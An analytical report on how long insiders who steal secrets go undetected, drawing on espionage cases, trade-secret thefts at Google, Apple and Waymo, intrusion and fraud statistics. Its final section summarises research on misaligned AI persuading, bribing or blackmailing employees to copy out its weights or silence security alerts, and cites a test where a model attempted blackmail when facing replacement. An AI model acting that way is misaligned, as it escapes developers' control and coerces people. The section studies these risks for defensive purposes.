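Some secrets involve no document system, and a file log cannot record what a guard learns by walking around a site. Bryan Underwood, a guard at an American consulate under construction in China, tried to sell access to the building, and classified photographs and information related to it, to Chinese intelligence, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Consulate Guard Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Communicate National Defense*.

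### How spies carried information, 1947 to 2015

Public cases give some idea of how often spies relied on paper, photographs or memory. Herbig counted the media mentioned in open sources for the 209 Americans in her database. The table leaves out two small categories (equipment, and microfiche or short-wave radio), but the percentages include them.

| Medium | Began 1947–1979 (73 mentions) | Began 1980–1989 (91 mentions) | Began 1990–2015 (106 mentions) |
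|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, on paper or as photographs | 51% (37) | 43% (39) | 30% (32) |
| Pictures or film taken of originals | 22% (16) | 14% (13) | 5% (5) |
| Photocopied pages | 11% (8) | 10% (9) | 13% (14) |
| Memory | 5% (4) | 13% (11) | 14% (15) |
| Electronic files | 3% (2) | 11% (10) | 28% (30) |

The 13% for memory in the 1980s is Herbig's figure, though 11 of 91 is closer to 12%.

These percentages are shares of mentions, and one person can count under several media. The average number of mentions per person rose from 1.1 in the first group to 1.6 in the last, so the percentages understate the share of people who used each medium, especially in the last group. If nobody counts twice under the same medium, 6%, 15% and 22% of the people in the three groups used memory, and 3%, 14% and 45% used electronic files. Part of both increases could reflect fuller reporting of recent cases.

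Governments often withhold how a spy passed secrets, so much of the information is missing. When no public source mentioned a medium, Herbig recorded it as not used, but warned that the spy might have used it. Memorization is probably the most undercounted method, because it leaves no film or memory card for investigators to seize. They usually have to learn about it from the spy, a recipient or a recorded conversation.

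The dates do not support the idea that audit trails pushed spies towards memorising secrets. Most of the rise in memory's share came in the 1980s, when many agencies still kept their secrets on paper. Electronic files then grew fastest, even though they are the easiest medium for an employer to log. The simplest explanation is that spies took information in whatever form their offices kept it. A shift towards memory after the monitoring order of October 2011 would barely show in these figures, because only three people in the last group began spying after the order.

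Even in that group, originals, photographs, photocopies and memory account for 66 of the 106 mentions (62%). Data-loss prevention software could not have detected most of this material leaving, though print logs might have recorded some of the originals. The electronic share may also overstate how often files left a government network. Herbig has no category for handwritten notes, and a researcher using her scheme might well count Laatsch's case under electronic files because he delivered typed versions of his notes on a thumb drive.

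### The limits of copying by hand

Copying by hand takes far too long for a bulk leak. Chelsea Manning downloaded 250,000 cables automatically in 13 days. Writing them out by hand at 50 minutes each would take about 208,000 hours, or 104 years of full-time work.

But even a small amount of information copied by hand can do serious harm, and it adds up over a long career. Mariam Thompson's handwritten note named three informants. An insider who copied one short report every working day would have about 250 after a year and 2,250 after nine. Limiting insiders to pen and paper therefore protects databases much better than it protects individual secrets.

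Notes can also be inaccurate. Laatsch warned his contact, "I cannot guarantee that every single word is completely correct". He thought any mistakes would be minor, which may be true for a political assessment, but one wrong character in a cipher key or one wrong dimension in a reactor drawing could make the copy useless. Memory is even less exact, so it suits conclusions, names and plans better than technical data.

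A recipient also has to decide whether a typed or handwritten copy is real. Laatsch tried to reproduce the original formatting and classification markings, but anybody could type those. He included identity cards in his first email to solve this problem, and they gave him away. A volunteer most needs to prove that an offer is genuine, and that proof can give investigators evidence that no workplace log contains. An established spy like Montes needs less proof, because a foreign service can check her reports against events over many years.

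Photographs are exact and quick to take, so a phone beside a classified screen is more dangerous than a notepad. Companies face the same problem when employees photograph their screens.

### Cameras, searches, colleagues and access limits

Cameras worked well against Laatsch and Schena partly because investigators had a particular person to watch, certainly in Laatsch's case and probably in Schena's. Watching everyone is much harder. An office with 1,000 desks produces 8,000 hours of footage in an eight-hour day. Even if a reviewer could get through eight hours of footage in one hour, the office would need 125 full-time reviewers. Software might pick out a phone in a room where phones are forbidden, but note-taking would be harder to flag because it is ordinary office work. Like audit trails, stored video is easier to use for checking a known suspect than for finding one.

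Video may also come too late to prevent a disclosure. Schena appeared to put his photographs into a message before he left the building, so the recipient could have had them before agents stopped him.

Searches at the exit can find paper that no computer has recorded. Suppose guards thoroughly search one departure in 50, chosen at random. Somebody who carries notes out on three days, as Laatsch did in April, has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.98³) of being searched. Over 100 such days the chance rises to 87%. Random searches are therefore most useful against the slow, careful insiders whom alerts for bulk copying miss. A search works only if guards recognise what they find, which is harder with handwriting, such as the notes Perez-Lugones allegedly took from a classified screen, than with a printed page that still has its markings.

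Colleagues can notice someone copying from a screen without any technology. Anderson reported that Laatsch tried to hide his notebook when co-workers walked past, so their presence at least made copying harder. But noticing is not enough, since Teixeira's colleagues saw him taking notes and still let him keep his access.

Limits on access work even against insiders who memorise reports, since they can't memorise what they have never seen. They also shorten the list of suspects after a leak. Laatsch told the undercover agent that his position gave him access to several collections of classified information. If he needed access only to their controls to do his job, the agency could have blocked him from reading the reports. It could not have blocked Montes from reading reports without stopping her from working on Cuba.

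Staff who run the monitoring need a further check, because an alert about one of them might otherwise go to that person or a close colleague. A separate team could review their activity and keep its case files where the monitoring staff cannot see them.

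## Trade-secret theft at Waymo, Apple and Google

Engineers who steal trade secrets usually want complete design files, which are too long to copy by hand as Laatsch did. They mostly move the files electronically, and this gives an employer's software more to detect. In several recent cases software raised the first alarm, which has rarely happened in known espionage cases. But some of those engineers had already been copying files for well over a year. In other cases nobody checked the records until the engineer resigned.

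### Levandowski: a download found after he left

Anthony Levandowski ran the Google team that developed lidar, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to map their surroundings. Google's self-driving project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019), Levandowski began taking small numbers of files in about October 2015. On 11 December he downloaded about 14,000 more from a password-protected server, and three days later he moved them from his work laptop to his personal one. He resigned without notice on 27 January 2016. In August of that year, Uber completed its purchase of the self-driving company he had founded.

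Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, about 14 months after the large download. In its complaint, quoted by KQED, Waymo said that one of its lidar suppliers had accidentally copied it on an email with drawings of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's own design. Levandowski's sudden resignation and Uber's purchase would have been good reasons to check his records even without the email, and the indictment does not state which of these events prompted the search.

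Waymo alleged that Anthony Levandowski had wiped his work laptop by installing a new operating system, which could have removed traces from the laptop but not from the server he had copied. Prosecutors credited a forensic investigation with revealing the download (Stone, 2019, *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing company's trade secrets for driverless cars*). Investigators recovered enough detail for 26 of the 33 charges to name a particular server file downloaded on 11 December.

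An alert for anyone who copied more than 1,000 files in a day would have caught him at once. Such an alert would be less useful in a software company than on a classified network, though, because engineers often copy a whole project onto a laptop to work on it.

The judge in the civil case referred the matter to prosecutors in May 2017, according to Fortune's *Ex-Uber Engineer Levandowski Charged by U.S. in Waymo Case* (2019). Prosecutors announced charges 27 months later. Levandowski pleaded guilty over one document, a weekly progress report, and received 18 months in prison. He admitted taking the file to benefit himself and Uber, the U.S. Department of Justice reported, and prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts. Download records can prove that someone copied a file, but a conviction for trade-secret theft also requires proof of what the person meant to do with it.

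### Zhang and Chen: a resignation and a colleague

Xiaolang Zhang designed circuit boards for Apple's secret self-driving car project. On 30 April 2018, just back from paternity leave, he told his supervisor he was resigning to be near his sick mother in China. He then mentioned he was joining XMotors, a Chinese electric-car company. The supervisor found him evasive and called in Apple's security staff, who cut off his access that day.

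They began reviewing Zhang's past activity on 1 May. According to FBI agent Proudfoot's *Criminal Complaint* (2018), one confidential database had logged 3,390 entries for him on 28 and 29 April, compared with 1,484 from July 2017 to March 2018. His daily average over those two days was roughly 300 times the earlier one. Badge records and camera footage placed him in the project's laboratories on the evening of Saturday 28 April, while he was still on leave, and he had left with a large box. On 2 May he admitted taking data and handed over his wife's laptop, to which he had transferred it.

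Even a simple alert would have flagged this, especially one that checked whether the employee was on leave. Nothing in the complaint suggests any alert went off. If someone had received one on Saturday night, Apple could have cut off Zhang's access before Sunday's downloads.

Zhang's copying went undetected for two days. But he also admitted removing two circuit boards and a server before his leave began on 1 April, so the hardware theft went unnoticed for at least a month. The FBI learned that he had bought a last-minute ticket to China and arrested him at San Jose airport on 7 July, 68 days after he resigned.

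A colleague was the first to notice suspicious behaviour by Jizhong Chen, another engineer on the project. On 11 January 2019 the colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens inside a secure workspace, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese man Jizhong Chen ‘stole Apple’s future-car secrets for company in China’*. Prosecutors said he admitted taking the photographs and backing up some 2,000 files to a personal hard drive. He said he took the pictures to support applications for other jobs within Apple.

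Fortune (2019) reported that the criminal complaint followed on 22 January. The FBI arrested Chen a day before he was due to fly to China, where he had applied for a job with a self-driving car company, according to *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019). The charges were public by 31 January, so the arrest came at most 20 days after the colleague saw him. Chen had been at Apple for about six months, so the copying cannot have gone unnoticed for longer than that.

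Jack Teixeira's colleagues also saw suspicious conduct, but mostly kept what they saw within the unit. Chen's colleague alerted Apple's security division, according to Business Insider. Apple gave everyone on the project in-person secrecy training, which may have made them more likely to report suspicions to security.

### Ding: six days or 566

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, worked on the supercomputers that train the company's AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

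Google had data-loss prevention software that monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Ding got past it in three steps:

1. He copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop.
2. He converted the notes into PDFs.
3. He uploaded the PDFs to his personal account.

Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection but did not explain why. The most likely reason is that a PDF made from a note lacks the original document's labels and has a different digital fingerprint. Software could still have searched the text for key phrases, though many innocent notes by Google engineers would contain the same phrases.

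At trial the government put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. That is about 25 documents a week. If each document had independently carried a one-in-200 chance of triggering an alert, the chance of none of the 1,255 triggering one would have been about 0.2%. Either the method hid the files from alerts almost completely, or alerts went off and nobody followed them up.

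On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed the uploads within six days and questioned him on 8 December. He said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads.

Ding resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. He had therefore gone undetected for 566 days, from the first upload to the interview, although Google caught the last upload after six days.

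Google could have run the same search on 8 December. The three-week delay probably mattered, because Ding downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own laptop that month.

Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December to make it seem that he was at the office. Google had an alert for employees whose badge and login appeared in different places, so the scans could have exposed him if he had logged in openly from China on one of those days. The indictment does not mention that the alert was triggered, so he may have stayed offline or disguised his location.

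The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing, and arrested him in March. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven counts of economic espionage for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

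The exact dates of the uploads helped Ding on the espionage counts. Prosecutors relied on his dealings in autumn 2023 to show that he meant to help Chinese state bodies, but his last charged upload was in the spring. Chhabria doubted that a jury could infer his earlier intentions from what he did months later.

### Two sisters and a camera

Google's software also gave the first warning in a case that prosecutors brought in February 2026. Samaneh Ghandali was a hardware engineer at Google, her sister Soroor was an intern there, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, worked for another chip company. All three are presumed innocent, and the account below is the government's, from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2026).

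In June 2022, shortly after Soroor's internship ended, Google detected that she had downloaded internal files to a USB drive. She signed a statement saying she had deleted them and sent nothing outside the company. But prosecutors allege that she had sent more than 35 files to a messaging app since March.

In July 2023 Google detected Samaneh uploading files to the same app. She had allegedly sent more than 300 since August 2021, about three a week. Google questioned her, cut off her access and dismissed her in September. She too signed a statement saying she had not shared anything.

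Google's software logged transfers to that app, so a full search of Soroor's activity in June 2022 should have revealed her 35 uploads. It might also have led Google to check her sister, a year before the second alert. As with Ding, the company seems to have treated the first alert as a problem with a few files and accepted the employee's word about the rest.

After Samaneh lost her access, she and Khosravi allegedly spent months photographing hundreds of screens that displayed the two companies' secrets. They already had the Google files on personal devices, which Google could not monitor. But about 24 of the photographs showed Khosravi's work computer, and Samaneh allegedly took those the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. No file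 left the machine, so his employer's data-loss prevention software had no transfer to block.

Prosecutors say the photography was meant to avoid detection. If they are right, the discovery of one method of theft led the couple to use another that was harder to record.

### A log review at xAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, alleges that Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, copied trade secrets to his own devices on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. It found the copying after 17 days, on 11 August, in what it called a routine review of security logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. Li was due to start at OpenAI eight days later. xAI sued him on 28 August, PPC Land reported.

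Li had left xAI two weeks before the review. The "routine" review could have been a scheduled check of everyone's logs, which might have found the copying even if he had stayed, or a check of departing employees' logs, prompted by his resignation. The case is therefore only modest evidence that companies catch insiders while they are still employed.

### Triggers and intervals

| Engineer | First known theft of files | What came first | Undetected period | Suspicion to arrest |
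|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski | October 2015 | Resignation, Uber's purchase or a supplier's email | 3 to 16 months | 30 to 43 months, to charges |
| Zhang | 28 April 2018 | Resignation | 2 days | 68 days |
| Chen (alleged) | Not public | Colleague | Up to about 6 months | At most 20 days |
| Ding | 21 May 2022 | Software | 566 days | About 3 months |
| Soroor Ghandali (alleged) | March 2022 | Software, after her internship ended | About 3 months | About 44 months |
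| Samaneh Ghandali (alleged) | August 2021 | Software | About 23 months | About 31 months |
| Li (alleged) | 25 July 2025 | Log review after resignation | 17 days | Civil suit after 17 days |

Software was the first to detect the theft in three of the seven cases, but all three were at Google and two involved the same family. Zhang and Li, who went unnoticed for the shortest times, both copied files within three days of resigning. Ding and Samaneh Ghandali stayed in their jobs and took a few files at a time, and each went unnoticed for more than 18 months. Zhang and Li were therefore detected sooner largely because they started copying so late.

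### Why companies wait for a resignation

Resignations give a company a short list of people to check. About 5,000 Apple employees were cleared to know about the car project when Zhang left. If a tenth of them resigned each year, security staff would have 500 departures to review, or about two per working day. Reviewing all 5,000 every day would take far more staff and produce many more false alarms.

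Departing employees are also more likely to have taken something, because a stolen design is most useful to an engineer who is about to join a rival or start one. Copying that would look normal in the middle of a project is harder to explain when the employee is about to leave. Companies already collect laptops and hold exit interviews, so reviewing the logs too adds little work.

Whether a review finds the theft depends on how far back it goes. Checking the 30 days before each resignation would have caught Zhang and Li but missed Levandowski's 14,000-file download, which he made 47 days before resigning. Ding's main series of uploads ran from 584 to 238 days before he resigned, so Google needed more than a year and a half of stored records to find them all.

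The law does little to make companies look for theft sooner. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it, and Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Lessons Learned From Prosecution of Google Employee for Theft of Trade Secrets*. JD Supra's *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict* reported that the court considered Google's protections reasonable, although Ding's uploads had gone unnoticed for more than 18 months. A company can therefore satisfy the law with access controls and logs that it rarely reads, much as an agency can meet the federal insider-threat standards without detecting anyone quickly.

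### Acting on suspicion

Once a company suspects someone, it can move much faster than a prosecutor. It owns the laptop, the account and the logs, so it can normally inspect them without a warrant. It can also suspend an employee on suspicion too weak to support an arrest. Apple cut off Zhang's access on the day he resigned and, with his consent, obtained his wife's laptop two days later. On 22 June, 53 days after the resignation, the FBI obtained a warrant to seize that laptop from Apple.

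Prosecutors have to prove that the files were trade secrets and that the suspect meant to misuse them. They can move quickly when a suspect is about to leave the country, as they did with Zhang and Chen. Otherwise, cases can take years. Google dismissed Samaneh Ghandali within about two months of its alert, but she was arrested about two and a half years later.

Government agencies also own their computers and could cut off a suspected spy just as quickly, but they often wait, as in Abraham Lemma's case, so that investigators can gather more evidence. Most companies care more about keeping the files from a competitor, so they have less reason to let the theft continue.

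A company that confronts a suspect before searching all their records gives them a chance to hide evidence. Ding kept working at Google for almost three weeks after his first interview, with the stolen files still in his cloud account. After Google revoked Samaneh Ghandali's access, she and Khosravi allegedly searched for how to delete communications and how long a phone company keeps messages.

### Spies do not hand in their notice

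A spy is most valuable while still employed, so an exit review may come decades too late. Ana Montes had spied for almost 17 years and was still employed when the FBI arrested her. Exit reviews are better suited to catching people like Brian Orr, who took data with him when he retired.

Ding and Samaneh Ghandali are better comparisons for espionage than Zhang or Li because they stayed in their jobs and copied slowly. They went undetected for about 19 and 23 months, no shorter than the at least 16 months that Lemma went unnoticed, even though Google had data-loss prevention software and investigators on staff.

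Google's engineers worked on a network connected to the internet, so software could monitor file transfers to an outside account. Classified networks have no such connection, so insiders usually have to carry material out on paper, on a disc or in their heads. But secure government rooms generally ban phones, whereas an engineer can photograph a work laptop at home.

Companies also tend to discover trade-secret theft when somebody uses the secrets. Waymo saw a circuit board that looked like its own, and Google learned that Ding was pitching a start-up to investors. An agency is less likely to get that kind of warning when an insider passes its reports to a foreign intelligence service.

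The practice that government agencies could adopt most directly is to search a person's whole history after the first alert, before asking the person to explain it. Such a search would have taken little effort when Michael Schena ignored the State Department's email warning, ten days before he photographed secret documents.

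## What intrusion and fraud statistics show about detection speed

Seven company cases are too few to give a typical detection time. There is much more data on hackers who break into computer networks and on employees who defraud their employers. The hacking figures show that detection has become far faster since 2011, but they are weak evidence about spies. The fraud figures are a closer match because a dishonest employee, like a spy, already has authorized access.

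### From 416 days to 14

Dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a computer network before being detected, is the hacking equivalent of an insider's undetected period. The best-known dwell-time figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* gives the global median for every year since 2011 and, from 2015, separate medians for intrusions that victims found themselves and those they learned of from others.

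| Year | All intrusions (days) | Found by the victim (days) | Victim told by others (days) | Share found by the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
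| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

Victims found a much larger share of intrusions themselves in 2017 than in 2011. That share has not risen since, yet the median time to detection has fallen from 101 days to 14, so the drop since 2017 must have another cause.

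The figures cover only intrusions that Mandiant investigated, mostly for its own clients, so they miss intrusions that were never noticed and may miss those that an organisation ended within an hour without outside help. The mix of clients and attackers also changes from year to year. But Mandiant groups intrusions by the year it investigated them, so a break-in that began in 2020 and came to light in 2025 is still included. This makes truncation much less of a problem than in Herbig's database.

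### Attackers who announce themselves

Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. Other gangs steal data and threaten to publish it. Both have to contact the victim to get paid, which ends the dwell time, just as publication ends the period in which a leak to the press goes undetected. Steve Ledzian, a Mandiant executive, told CISO MAG that “breach disclosure is now in the control of the attacker, not the victim”.

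More such attacks can lower the median even if defenders get no better at finding intrusions. Suppose that out of 100 intrusions, attackers announce 20 on day 5 and defenders find the other 80 on day 60. The median is 60 days. If attackers announce 55 and defenders still take 60 days to find the other 45, the median drops to 5 days. The average falls much less, from 49 days to about 30, because it still reflects the slow cases.

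Mandiant has acknowledged this effect. A surge in ransomware may have influenced the fall to 24 days in 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*. Google Cloud also named ransomware among the factors that helped bring the median down to 10 days in 2023.

*M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) reports that in 2024 the median detection time was 26 days when police, security companies or other outsiders warned the victim, and 5 days when the attackers did. The table gives a combined median of 11 days. Attackers made only about a quarter of these notifications, but including them more than halved the median. In 2025, including them lowered it by just one day, from 26 to 25, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how detection times vary among the other cases.

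Attackers announcing their own intrusions cannot explain the whole decline, though. They announced only 14% of intrusions in 2025, and 61.6% of all intrusions came to light within 30 days. Even if that 61.6% included every announced intrusion, more than half of the others (47.6 of the remaining 86 percentage points) came to light within 30 days. The median without announced intrusions was therefore at most 30 days, compared with 78 days for all intrusions in 2018. The median is also at most 30 days if all ransomware cases are left out, even those that victims discovered themselves.

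The median detection time for intrusions that victims found themselves also fell, from 50.5 days in 2018 to 9 in 2025, so some of the improvement is probably real. But a change in the type of attacker could also explain part of this drop. A criminal who wants to steal customer records and leave within a week works faster and is easier to detect than a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years.

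### Espionage intrusions: 122 days

The median time to detection for espionage intrusions in 2025 was 122 days, almost nine times the overall median. Mandiant attributed the rise in the overall median from 11 days to 14 largely to long-running espionage and to North Koreans who take IT jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for their government. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers it encountered that year, up from 8% in 2024. The rise therefore doesn't show that defenders got worse. An influx of ransomware could likewise lower the median without any improvement by defenders.

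One year's figure is not enough to establish whether network spies are being caught sooner than before, but it does show that the overall median is a poor guide to how quickly they are caught. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that espionage groups often hide in equipment such as routers, which usually cannot run the security software that monitors ordinary computers.

Long intrusions can also outlast the logs that record them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a shorter edition for executives, describes cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to a network. Intruders in these cases went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90. In an average case, the logs for the first 303 days would be gone by the time anyone noticed the intruder. Espionage intrusions overall have a median of 122 days, so the same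 policy would erase the start of at least half of them. Longer storage would help investigators establish how the intruder got in and what was taken.

The North Korean workers also went undetected for a median of 122 days, and several stayed for more than a year. They are the group in the data most like insiders, because their employers gave them accounts. Insiders of all kinds accounted for only 6% of the 2025 intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify, and most of those insiders were North Korean IT workers.

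### Employee fraud: 12 months

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud means using one's job for personal gain by deliberately misusing the employer's money or property. Examples include billing for work nobody did, taking bribes and stealing stock.

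The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, but 5% went on for more than five years. The median duration rose with the perpetrator's rank, from 8 months for ordinary employees to 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives, who can more easily override checks on their own conduct.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Just over half of the tips came from employees and about a third from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. Automated monitoring of transactions or data first detected no more than 5% of the frauds.

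Fraud detection has sped up far less than intrusion detection has in Mandiant's figures. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' Report to the Nations, the median time before a fraud was detected fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 in the 2022 edition and has stayed there. Tips have been the most common method of detection in every edition since 1996, a period in which most offices moved their records onto computers.

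### Does monitoring shorten fraud?

Frauds lasted a median of 9 months at organisations that proactively monitored and analysed their data and 16 months at those that did not. ACFE lists such monitoring among the most effective controls, but this comparison cannot establish how much of the seven-month difference it caused, because organisations that monitor their data differ from the rest in many other ways.

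Larger organisations were more likely to have monitoring, which was in place at 58% of those with at least 100 employees but only 17% of smaller ones. They were also much more likely to have a hotline for tips (85% against 24%), an internal audit department and a specialist fraud team, any of which could have led to faster detection.

An invented example shows how large a gap size alone could produce. Suppose that 100 frauds take place in larger organisations, which always need 8 months to find them, and 100 in small ones, which always need 20. Monitoring makes no difference to either. At ACFE's rates, 58 of the frauds in larger organisations and 17 of those in small ones would happen under monitoring:

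- **With monitoring:** (58 × 8 + 17 × 20) / 75, or about 10.7 months on average.
- **Without monitoring:** (42 × 8 + 83 × 20) / 125, or about 16 months on average.

Monitoring would appear to save more than five months while doing nothing at all.

ACFE's results on codes of conduct give more reason for doubt. Organisations with a code detected fraud in 12 months, compared with 18 for those without one. A code may encourage a few people to report a colleague, but it seems unlikely to save six months by itself. More likely, organisations with one are better run in general, and the same could be true of those that monitor their data.

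Alerts were also too rare to explain the gap directly. About half of the frauds (49%) happened at organisations with proactive monitoring. Even if these included all the frauds that automated monitoring first detected (5% of the total), those cases would make up only about 10% of the group, which could hardly lower the median from 16 months to 9.

Monitoring could still have helped indirectly. An analyst might spot strange payments and pass them to internal auditors, and the survey would then attribute the detection to the auditors. The frauds that automated monitoring caught had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for those exposed by tips. This may be because software detects fraud faster, but it may also be because software catches the frauds that are easiest to find. A company could test this by introducing monitoring at randomly chosen branches and comparing how long frauds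 lasted there and at its other branches.

### Which figures apply to spies

Mandiant's overall median of 14 days mostly describes intrusions by outsiders, some of whom announce their presence to the victim. It therefore can't indicate how long a spy with legitimate access would go undetected.

The 122-day figure for espionage intrusions is more relevant, because those intruders want to stay hidden and keep collecting information. But they have to break in and then use stolen passwords or hidden software that defenders can look for. An employee who logs in normally and reads files for work gives defenders less to find, so detecting an insider probably takes longer than 122 days.

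The same figure for North Korean IT workers covers people with real work accounts, but an employer can expose them by discovering that their identities are false, without noticing anything wrong with what they do on the network. Identity checks would not expose most spies, such as a genuine employee who starts spying after ten years in the job.

Of these figures, ACFE's 12 months is the best starting point. It covers real employees who abused access they were supposed to have, and, like dwell time, it ends at detection rather than arrest. It is probably still too short for a spy, because stolen money leaves a gap in the accounts and gives customers or suppliers who lose out a reason to complain. A spy who copies a report leaves the original in place, and the foreign service that receives the copy wants the arrangement to continue.

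Herbig's database supports the same conclusion. Among the Americans who began spying between 1990 and 2015 and passed something on, 34 of 48 (71%) lasted at least a year and 25% lasted at least five. Among the frauds in ACFE's data, 44% lasted more than a year and 5% more than five. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because Herbig measures duration up to the arrest rather than to detection.

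There are also reasons why a spy might be caught sooner than a fraudster. Agencies with classified networks are supposed to monitor them closely, while many of the organisations in the fraud study had no monitoring. A defector or informant inside the foreign service a spy works for could also expose the spy. But Abraham Lemma at the State Department and Linwei Ding at Google both went unnoticed for longer than the typical fraud.

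## How long an insider recruited by an AI system might go unnoticed

Researchers have begun to describe insider threats in which an AI system, rather than a human handler, persuades an employee to pass on information, grant access or act for it. No case had been publicly documented as of early December 2026. Any estimate of how long such an insider would go undetected must therefore rely on human cases, such as employee fraud, which goes undetected for a median of 12 months.

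### The scenario

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes how a misaligned system, one that pursues a goal contrary to those of its developers or users, could bribe, blackmail or persuade an AI company's employees into widening its access or copying out its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model without the company's safeguards. Some employees might help in good faith because the system had convinced them that it deserved freedom. Financial disclosure, which Robert Hanssen named as the strongest deterrent to spying, would probably not expose them.

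*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) develops five detailed scenarios, two of which resemble the insider cases. In one, a lead security engineer grows attached to his company's AI over three months and copies its weights to a private server before the company retires it. A colleague who has to approve part of the transfer does so because he trusts the engineer. In the other, an analyst faces more than 300 security alerts in 90 minutes and accepts the AI's advice to silence a group of them, which also hides the AI's misconduct.

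The engineer knows he is breaking the rules, and colleagues might notice that he is hiding something. The analyst does not know she is helping the AI, so her behaviour would not make anyone suspicious, but she would probably tell investigators everything as soon as they asked.

Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to rate the five scenarios. The median rating was "realistic" or "very realistic" for four of them. On average, the raters thought that a scheming AI's persuasion would raise the chance of a harmful decision by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. They disagreed widely, including over whether an emotional bond with an AI could lead someone to make such a decision. Eight raters are too few to resolve that disagreement, and they were asked to assume that the AI was already scheming.

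Companies may also overlook the risk when they plan. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares British guidance on insider risk with a sample safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sample left out the possibility that an AI might influence employees.

### Evidence that AI can persuade or recruit people

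The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from experiments on political opinions and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 19,000 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, where conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, AI moved people's views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. In another, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

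Giving money to charity is very different from committing a crime. The AI also lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, which suggests that the advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly. That might help an AI win an argument about safety rules, but it may matter less in recruiting a spy, since Aldrich Ames wanted money and Mariam Thompson was helping a man with whom she had an online romance.

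Some evidence suggests that models will also try coercion. Dassanayake and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. The test put no real employee under pressure, so it doesn't show how often such blackmail would succeed.

AI agents can already hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied 303 job postings on RentAHuman, a website built for this purpose. About a third came through channels meant for software, although a person could have been behind any of them. The site listed the employer as human in 300 of the 303, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether an AI was hiring them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how responsibility becomes diffuse when a user instructs an agent, which then hires a stranger. RentAHuman's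 workers are outsiders without authorised access, so the site is weak evidence about insiders, but it does show that someone could work for an AI without knowing it.

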